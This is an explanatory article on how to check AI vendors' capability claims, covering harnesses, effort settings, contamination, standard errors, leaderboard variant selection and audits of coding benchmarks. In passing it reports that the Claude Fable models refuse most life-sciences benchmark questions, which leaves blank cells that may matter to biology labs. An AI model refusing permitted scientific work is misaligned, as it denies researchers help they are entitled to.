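# Advertised and effective capabilities of AI models: how to check a vendor's claims

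## What vendors claim about a model, and four ways a claim can fail

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, advertise them with numbers. A launch announcement will say how much text a model can take in, what share of test problems it solved, how it ranks against rivals and how often it makes things up. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how AI laboratories promote new models with coding scores and how companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. Regulators and journalists also rely on such figures.

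The scores a vendor publishes usually come from real tests, but a buyer wants to know how well the model will perform the buyer's own tasks through the product as sold. This is the model's effective capability, as opposed to the best result the vendor reports. A law firm and a games studio that license the same model see the same published scores, but its effective capability will be different for each because they use it for different tasks.

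### The claims and where they appear

A specification states a property of the product. Vendors most often advertise the context window, the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one request. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. "Cat" would normally take one token and "unverifiable" perhaps three. AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI documents a window of about 1,050,000 tokens for its GPT-6 Astra model, with answers of up to 128,000 tokens and a higher price for requests over roughly 272,000 tokens.

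The prompt and the answer generally share the context window. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes on the engineering of language models, an application with a window of 8,192 tokens that reserves 1,500 for the answer has 6,692 left for standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Raschka also distinguishes the window from the effective context length, which is the longest input at which a model still meets a stated standard on a stated task. A model can accept a long contract and still miss an important clause, so a buyer may learn little from the advertised window even when it is accurate.

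A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tasks are to fix reported faults in popular Python projects. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's main rival, explains that a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. The score is the percentage of tasks that pass, and it depends on the harness and the reasoning effort as well as the model. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, retries and time limits. A footnote to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, records that the harness for one coding benchmark included a message asking for clean code and no needless test files. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers.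 GPT-6 Astra's settings run from low to max, and a customer who picks low will generally get a cheaper and weaker answer.

Vendors also rank their models against rivals. On a public leaderboard, the benchmark's owner or an outside group lists models in order of score. A vendor's own claim to have the best model is less closely tied to scores. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but a table later in the same post shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on a general index of intelligence.

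Vendors also publish safety and accuracy figures, which measure how often a model invents facts, obeys a malicious instruction or oversteps its authority. Some appear in the launch post, but the fuller account is in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. For example, in the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Many safety figures, including several in OpenAI's table, come from internal tests that outsiders cannot simply download and run.

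Claims change as they move from these documents into sales material. *Sekilas tentang GPT-6 Astra*, an Indonesian product page from the reseller CometAPI, concludes from the 1.05-million-token window that the model suits applications that need large code repositories or long documents to hand. That may be true, but the specification is a limit on what the model accepts, and the reseller has turned it into a judgement on what the model does well. The labels on products change too. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, reports a warning from the research firm Gartner about "agent washing", the practice of renaming old chatbots and automation tools as AI agents.

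### The four questions

A headline figure can part company with effective capability at four points, and each has its own question.

1. Does the score reproduce?
2. Does the test measure what its name says?
3. Is the model served the one that was scored?
4. Does the score carry over to the user's work?

Official guidance for testers also covers these questions. The main text is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It uses "construct validity" for whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and "external validity" for whether results hold under real-world conditions. It also warns that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. A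 good answer to one question doesn't answer the others. On the first two, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it should cover.

A hypothetical claim illustrates each failure. A vendor announces that its new model solved 400 of the 500 tasks in a coding benchmark, a score of 80%.

Suppose an outside tester cannot reproduce the vendor's score. The vendor's harness gave the model two tries at each task and counted a success if either worked, while the tester allowed one try and got 55%. Both figures can be correct. If each try has a 55% chance of success and the tries are independent, both fail about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45), so at least one succeeds about 80% of the time. Real benchmarks mix easy tasks with hopeless ones, so a second try usually adds less than this. A developer can expect roughly the vendor's score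 if they can run the model twice and recognise the better result, but only the tester's if they need the code right the first time.

Even if anyone can reproduce the score exactly, the tasks may be a problem. Suppose 400 of the 500 tasks come from public projects whose repairs were online before the model's training ended, and the other 100 are newer. The model solves 340 of the older tasks (85%) and 60 of the newer ones (60%), which again makes 400. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, would explain the difference, but the newer tasks might also be harder. And if all 500 tasks are small repairs in one programming language, a buyer who takes "coding" to mean designing a system from scratch learns very little from the score about whether the model can do that.

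Even when a vendor's test is sound, the customer may not get the model that was tested. Suppose the vendor tested the model at maximum reasoning effort, but the product defaults to medium effort, at which the model solves 70% of coding requests. Suppose also that a safety filter flags one coding request in ten and sends it to a weaker model that solves 50%, which engineers call a fallback. If the flagged requests are typical of the rest, the customer's rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

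Last, a correct score may not carry over to the customer's own work. Suppose the vendor's 80% score reproduces, the tasks are fresh and varied, and the customer gets the same model that the vendor scored. The customer, however, is an insurer with thirty-year-old software, few automated tests and unwritten house rules that only six engineers know. The insurer draws 50 jobs from its own backlog, and its engineers accept 24 of the model's attempts. The model's effective capability on that work is 48%, with a chance error of about seven percentage points either way because the sample is so small.

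### Why gaps arise without deceit

All of this can happen with honest vendors when scores are worth a great deal, as they have been for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed in 1987 that the best AI did no better than "dumb" statistical methods, which helped bring on a long funding shortage. In 2012 an image-recognition benchmark, ImageNet, helped end it. Branford and Kraft write in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the laboratories that top the benchmark rankings today gain downloads, citations and public trust. They trace the resulting harms largely to normal practices that each laboratory could defend on its own.

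One such practice is tuning the set-up. Vendors should do this up to a point, since a tester learns little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the harness alone made a difference of up to 11% for one model on SWE-bench Verified and up to 15% for another. The test machine also matters, because a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic tried six allocations of machine resources on one benchmark to see how far they shifted the score. A vendor will track down set-up problems that hurt its own model but has much less reason to do so for a competitor's. The International Network recommends tuning on one portion of the tasks and reporting results on another, and it counts failure to do this among the most common and consequential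 mistakes in the field.

Vendors also choose which of the hundreds of available tests to show; Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445. Suppose two equally good models take 40 tests and luck decides each one. Each model will win about 20, and either vendor could publish a table of only the tests its model won. This selection can also leave whole subjects thinly covered. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, reports that a single accuracy score is often the only measure of social bias in recent commercial releases.

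A model's score can also depend on the setting used. Under its table, OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort" and that it tested in a research environment or through its developer interface, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. A customer runs one setting at a time and pays for it. Publishing the maximum is still defensible. Epoch AI also uses each model's highest score across settings in its capabilities index, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. That figure is useful for judging how far the technology has come, but it is a poor basis for a purchasing budget.

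Training is the hardest influence to see from outside. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) observes that developers may run benchmarks throughout a model's development for frequent signals of progress. A team that checks a score every week easily starts working to raise it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that teams want great launch figures, so they take inspiration from the tests when they design training exercises. He thought they did this inadvertently. He compared today's models to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and becomes one of the best. He would expect a classmate who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well to have the better career. He offered this as a possible explanation for the gap between test results and real-world performance,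 and he relied partly on hearsay about other companies, so it is only informed opinion.

Some vendors go further. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". But a buyer who looks only for cheating will miss most of the gap between advertised and effective capabilities.

### What restrains vendors

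Anyone with an account can pay to re-run a public benchmark, and a vendor's rivals have the strongest motive to do so. Rivals also check the footnotes to each other's results. On one test of computer use, Anthropic had published figures based on modified tasks and grading. OpenAI left those figures out of its comparison and reported Claude's scores under the official settings instead.

Outside testers provide a second check, and their results are more favorable to vendors than the vendors' incentives would suggest. Epoch AI compared laboratories' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with scores from its own runs, and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. This is evidence against large-scale inflation, at least on a well-known test that is simple to run. It is weaker evidence against small exaggerations, because with so few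 questions and a model scoring around 80%, such a comparison can detect only gaps of more than about five points. It is also of limited use for judging claims about coding tests, where scores depend far more on the harness.

Outside results are also cited less often than vendors' own. The figures that Epoch AI and similar groups produce "are not the numbers that are most often cited", according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. Testers also still lack common standards. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST issued in early 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

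Customers who test models themselves are probably the strongest restraint on vendors' claims, because they can take their money elsewhere. OpenAI's launch post quotes Cognition, which makes a coding agent, and the trading firm Jane Street on how GPT-6 Astra performed on their internal benchmarks. Vendors choose which customers to quote, but they cannot easily train towards private tasks they have never seen, and a firm that keeps a set of such tasks can check each new release itself. If Sweeney is right that hype too often closes the deal, far too few buyers do this. Building a first set takes little work. Anthropic recommends that teams building AI agents start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

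## Reading a launch table and re-running its scores

OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The page has a 40-row results table followed by 17 numbered footnotes. The table has columns for Astra, OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.6 Sol, three of Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone can read all of this in half an hour, and doing so is the easiest way to start checking whether a score reproduces, since nobody can reproduce a score without knowing the conditions behind it.

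Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's strongest model in the table, in 15 of the 17 rows that give a figure for both. But 23 rows have no figure for Fable 5.1, and the footnotes change what several of the other rows mean.

### What the table compares

The widest gap is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI says it used its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". It doesn't name the settings there, but it had described them five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record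 of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning and summarises the record when it grows too long (compaction). With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The foundation that owns the benchmark then ran Astra both ways, at all six effort settings, on games outside the public set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run, shown here to the nearest $100:

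| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's two settings |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,300) | 98.4% ($18,100) |
| max | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |

The 99.9% is real. The benchmark's owner obtained it for less than the cost of any run on the standard harness, and any developer can switch on the same two settings. But it isn't directly comparable with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score comes from the standard harness, and the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. Reporters can easily miss this, and TNW says its own launch coverage repeated 99.9% against 7.8% without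 the caveat. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in the same row deserves similar caution, because TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness to use, and both have reasonable arguments. ARC Prize wants to test every model through the same minimal interface, so that differences in score come from the models. OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as OpenAI's customers. The right-hand column is more useful to a developer who will build on OpenAI's interface with both settings on, and the left-hand column is more useful to a firm that wants to swap models in and out of one neutral framework.

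OpenAI says its scores are the maximum at any effort, and ARC Prize's figures show how much that can matter. With the two settings on, effort makes little difference, and Astra gets 96.7% even with no reasoning. On the standard harness, a customer who chose low effort would get 17.5%, less than a third of the best result there. OpenAI's table has one number per row, so a reader cannot tell in which of the other 39 rows the score depends heavily on effort. According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at max effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort, the best of the six runs.

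The rivals' scores need the same care. In two tests, the scores listed for Fable come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards, so they may overstate the performance of the product that most customers can buy. On BenchCAD, where Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 95.9% to 84.3%, the Claude scores come from a version of the test with three modifications, and a reader has to look up Anthropic's system card to learn what they were. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, using its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Where Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI let Opus 5 answer instead. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, OpenAI lifted the six-hour time limit for its own two models, though it says they are fast enough for this to make little difference.

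Even a comparison with a vendor's own older model can mislead. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, the table lists Astra at 39.0% and the older Sol at 5.5%, a sevenfold improvement. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a 300-turn limit in the test lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Measured against 11.5%, the improvement is a little over threefold.

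Thirteen rows have no competitor's figure. OpenAI explains three of them, all in the life sciences, by saying that the Fable models refuse most of the questions. For a biology laboratory, those refusals may matter more than any score in the table. Another blank is on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where OpenAI lists Astra at 67.0 but gives no figure for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, puts Fable 5.1 first with 70. OpenAI may not have had that figure when it drew up the table, but the cell was still empty on 5 September.

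Eight rows are labeled "internal", so outsiders can't re-run them. One measures how well models move databases from one system to another. Astra scored 63.9% on it, and Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%. A buyer with databases to move can use this result only as a reason to shortlist Astra.

None of this shows that OpenAI rigged the table. It included results where Astra lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test on which Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% and Astra scores 57.2%. OpenAI also disclosed nearly everything above in its own footnotes.

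### How much of a lead is luck

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and a model that did well on this sample might have done a little worse on another. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, on a test of *n* questions, it is

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. The model's true level, meaning the score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions, will lie within two standard errors of the measured score about 95 times in 100, so here it is probably between 80% and 90%. Because of the square root, a tester needs four times as many questions to halve the standard error.

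To find the standard error of the gap between two scores, the tester squares each score's standard error, adds the squares and takes the square root. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% and Fable 5.1 93.7%. Astra's lead over Gemini amounts to one or two questions. The standard errors for Astra and Fable are 1.4 and 1.7 points, which combine to 2.2. Astra's lead of 2.3 points over Fable is therefore about one standard error, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. This calculation treats the two results as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so some of the luck is common to both. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but launch tables don't include the results for each question.

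The formula gives an error of zero at a score of 100%, even though a model that solves 20 tasks out of 20 could still have a true success rate as low as 86%. It also covers only chance variation, and a different harness or prompt can change a score much more than chance does.

Scores on small tests have wide margins of error, which matters in a dispute about the Astra page. TNW reports that a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the page and found that five figures had changed after publication. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%; the page of 5 September has 87.8%. Astra's rate of invented answers on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese account of Fortune's story, includes OpenAI's explanation that most results vary by a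 few points with the model version, the harness and the run, and that it made the corrections to give its best estimate of the performance users can get.

That explanation is plausible for the mathematics score. According to the reference wiki systems-analysis.ru, the current Tier 4 has 43 problems, but the percentages in OpenAI's table fit a test of 41, where 87.8% is 36 problems solved, 78% is 32 and 83% is 34. The difference of nearly ten points is therefore four problems, and the standard error at that level is about five points.

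Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for the invented answers. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who spoke to Fortune (2026), looked for the method in Astra's system card and found that it omits even the number of test items. A change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be luck on a test of 200 items, but on 5,000 items it would mean that something about the test or the model had changed. Reuel and Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions to push a score up. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI took a milder view, telling Fortune that scores often move in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would have settled most of this argument.

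### A checklist for a launch table

The order below puts first the steps that save the most work later.

1. Save a dated copy of the page, and note the version number of each benchmark. The figures may change within hours.
2. Mark the three or four rows closest to the intended use and ignore the rest.
3. Read the general statement under the table. If the scores are maxima across effort settings, look for results at the setting you would pay for, first on the benchmark owner's site. If there are none, treat the score as a ceiling.
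4. Follow every footnote on the marked rows. Beside each score write who ran the test, with which harness, how many attempts and what time limit. Where the two sides of a comparison differ on any of these, cross out the comparison and keep the individual scores.
5. Check that each rival's column refers to a product on sale with its normal safeguards, and that it is that company's best current model.
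6. Fill the blank cells from the rivals' own launch pages and from public leaderboards.
7. Set internal tests aside as leads to follow up on your own tasks.
8. Find the number of questions and work out the standard error. If a lead is less than two combined standard errors, count it as a tie.

A buyer interested in general reasoning would strike out the Astra table's ARC-AGI-3 comparison at step 4 and its GPQA Diamond ranking at step 8.

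### Picking the luckiest variant

A developer usually finishes training with several candidate versions of a model and has to choose one. If it chooses by benchmark score and then publishes that same score, the published score is biased upward, because picking the highest score favors versions that did well partly by chance.

Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants on 198 questions and publishes the best score. Each variant has a true level of 85% and about a 6.7% chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The chance that none of the ten does so is 0.933^10, or 50%, so half the time the best score will be at least 1.5 standard errors above the true level. The average excess is 1.54 standard errors. One standard error here is 2.5 points, so the company can expect to publish about 89%. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard errors for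 the better of two to 1.16 for the best of five, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty. In practice it will often be smaller, because variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, which makes their chance errors partly shared. A fresh test removes the excess, because the chosen variant's luck on the first test doesn't carry over.

The best-known case of selection involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests.

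In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which immediately took second place on a leaderboard. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* recounts how reporters noticed that developers could not download the version ranked there. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customised entry's contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which also warned that the differences between neighbouring models were often marginal. A careful reader could have spotted the problem in Meta's launch post, which, as Willison quotes it, credited the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

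Meta executive Ahmad Al-Dahle issued a denial at the time. Yann LeCun later admitted that results had been fudged and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. If so, each published score came from a real model, but no customer could get all of them in one product.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 unreleased variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories tested none. A company could test as many variants as the leaderboard's operators had room for, see the ratings and publish only the model it liked best. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

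The team also tried the method by entering one model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The team then entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, and they received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap was noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can enter twice and keep the better result benefits from the noise. The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how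 widely the variants differ, and put the true gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Picking the best of many equally good variants inflates an Arena rating only slightly. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of roughly six points, so the best of 50 such variants would gain about 2.25 times that, or 14 points, by chance. That could move a model up a few places in a crowded part of the table, but users would barely notice the difference, since a 14-point lead means winning 52% of contests. When variants differ in how well they please voters, as Meta's customised Maverick did, the winner has a real advantage that fresh votes will confirm. The buyer then needs to know whether the winning variant is the one on sale, and whether pleasing voters is the ability they need.

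Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. A company that wants a rating just before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It did not adopt their two main proposals, a ban on withdrawing scores and a fixed limit on private variants, and companies may still test several variants and get the results privately. Readers who can wait a few weeks should therefore ignore preliminary ratings.

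### What happens when outsiders run the test again

The most direct way to test a published score is to re-run the benchmark. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond is still a useful example of how to do this across companies. For each developer, Epoch took the best model it had tested itself, from releases between 2023 and 2025, and collected the developer's own score from a paper, blog post or model page. It treated its own score as the true value and checked whether the developer's score differed from it by more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

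| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
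| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences exceeds one standard error, so none comes near the threshold, including the one for Maverick, which was released amid the leaderboard affair. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Developers reported the other seven scores themselves.

Six of those seven are higher than Epoch's. If developers' scores were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The average excess is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about one point. This is weak evidence that developers' scores are slightly higher in general, and there are innocent explanations, such as a developer knowing best how to prompt its own model.

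The comparison would also often miss small inflation. If a developer had inflated its score by three points and Epoch's standard error was 2.6, the comparison would flag the inflation only about one time in five. Comparing the answers question by question would catch it more often. Epoch's standard errors include the chance variation from which questions were chosen, which affects both parties alike when they use the same 198 questions, and a question-by-question comparison would remove most of that variation. This limitation matters little to a buyer, since two or three points on a science benchmark should rarely decide a purchase.

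The gap was much larger on FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built from hundreds of unpublished problems that take a specialist hours or days. When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, it gave a score that Fortune (2025) put at "a shade over 25%", while other models scored less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025) that the model did worse in Epoch's own results, published on 18 April, than OpenAI had originally stated. Epoch's figure was around 10%.

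The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The two scores have standard errors of about 3.2 and 1.8 points, so the gap is about four times their combined standard error. Three things differed between the tests.

The first was computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said at the demonstration that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation for each answer. According to BusinessGhana's reprint of the original news story, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch later found. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public o3 was a different model with less computing power behind it, according to the same story.

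The questions were also different. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the larger set contains the smaller one, and all 29 were among the 180, o3 would have scored 16% on the smaller set. If the 180 also included the ten problems that Epoch had since made public, and o3 solved all of those, its score would reach 22%. Even these very generous assumptions leave the score below 25%, so computing power or the change of model must explain some of the gap. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs and could not divide the gap any further.

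OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and has the solutions to all but a held-out set, and that Epoch should have communicated this more clearly. The held-out problems allow a check on whether access helps. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports Epoch's 2026 test of GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those held out. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 55% of those held out. Neither difference is statistically significant, so these results show no sign that access raised the scores, though the held-out groups are too small to exclude a modest effect.

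The ARC-AGI-3 result is the clearest match from 2026. The benchmark's owner got the published 99.9% with OpenAI's two settings on. Artificial Analysis scored Astra 61 and 67 on its two indices, and OpenAI's table lists the same numbers. Those scores come from Artificial Analysis's own tests, so the agreement shows only that OpenAI copied them correctly.

A low score from an outside evaluator can result from problems in the evaluator's own testing. Epoch reports in its FrontierMath notes that connection errors forced it to mark 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 answers as wrong, which may have lowered the model's score by up to three points. The same problem affected 21 answers from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and may have lowered its score by up to seven. In November 2025, Epoch allowed ten times as many tokens per problem because models kept running out, so scores from before and after that change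 aren't directly comparable.

To re-run a score, a buyer mostly has to match the vendor's benchmark version, model name, effort setting and number of attempts, and use the vendor's harness if it is public. The cost varies widely. One pass through GPQA Diamond with Astra costs about $100, at $50 per million output tokens and assuming 10,000 tokens per answer. ARC Prize's cheapest run of Astra cost more than $17,000.

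Suppose the vendor reports 85% on GPQA Diamond and the buyer gets 80%. The standard errors are 2.5 and 2.8 points, which combine to 3.8, so the gap is 1.3 standard errors, too small to show a real difference. A gap of eight points would need an explanation. The buyer should first count the failed connections and cut-off answers in their own logs, then ask the vendor for its harness and its answer to each question.

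## Checking whether the benchmark measures what its name says

Even if outsiders reproduce a score exactly, the test itself may be flawed. For example, OpenAI helped create the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but abandoned it in February 2026 and advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. It withdrew that advice that July. Both times, its auditors had read individual tasks, which a buyer can also do on a small scale.

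### From a real bug fix to a graded task

*SWE-bench* (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that resolved a reported problem, installed properly and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks.

A model attempting a task gets the problem report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the fix itself or the tests. The tester applies the model's change and runs the hidden tests. The model fails the task if any test fails, even one that passed before the change.

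Grading a model's code with the developers' tests takes little effort and needs no human judge, but the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix. They already knew what that fix looked like, down to the function names, so a model could solve the problem in a different way and still fail the tests.

OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each, to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the resulting set of 500 tasks. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one, so changing the tasks doubled the model's score.

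The "SWE" in SWE-bench Verified stands for software engineering, but the benchmark's tasks cover only a small part of it. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that about 90% of the tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small repairs to a Python web application, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new payments system for a bank.

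### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test, so it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each task and that they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

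In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model that chose any other name would fail. In 26 more, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single problem in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

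The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that a model kept failing, and faulty tasks are far more likely to be in that group. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had found 14 faulty tasks among 40 that the five leading systems had all failed. They estimated that only 5% to 10% of the full test was faulty, so careful reviewers evidently disagree about what makes a task unfair.

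Even if only 16.4% of tasks are faulty, that matters a lot near the top of the ranking. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and faulty tasks could account for most of those failures.

The audit also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them depended on the parameter `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter.

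### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI had designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid both problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. They left out trivial edits, and the original fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files. They also added written requirements so that a model would know what the tests would check. To limit contamination, they took 731 public and 858 unpublished tasks from projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, and another 276 from startups' private code.

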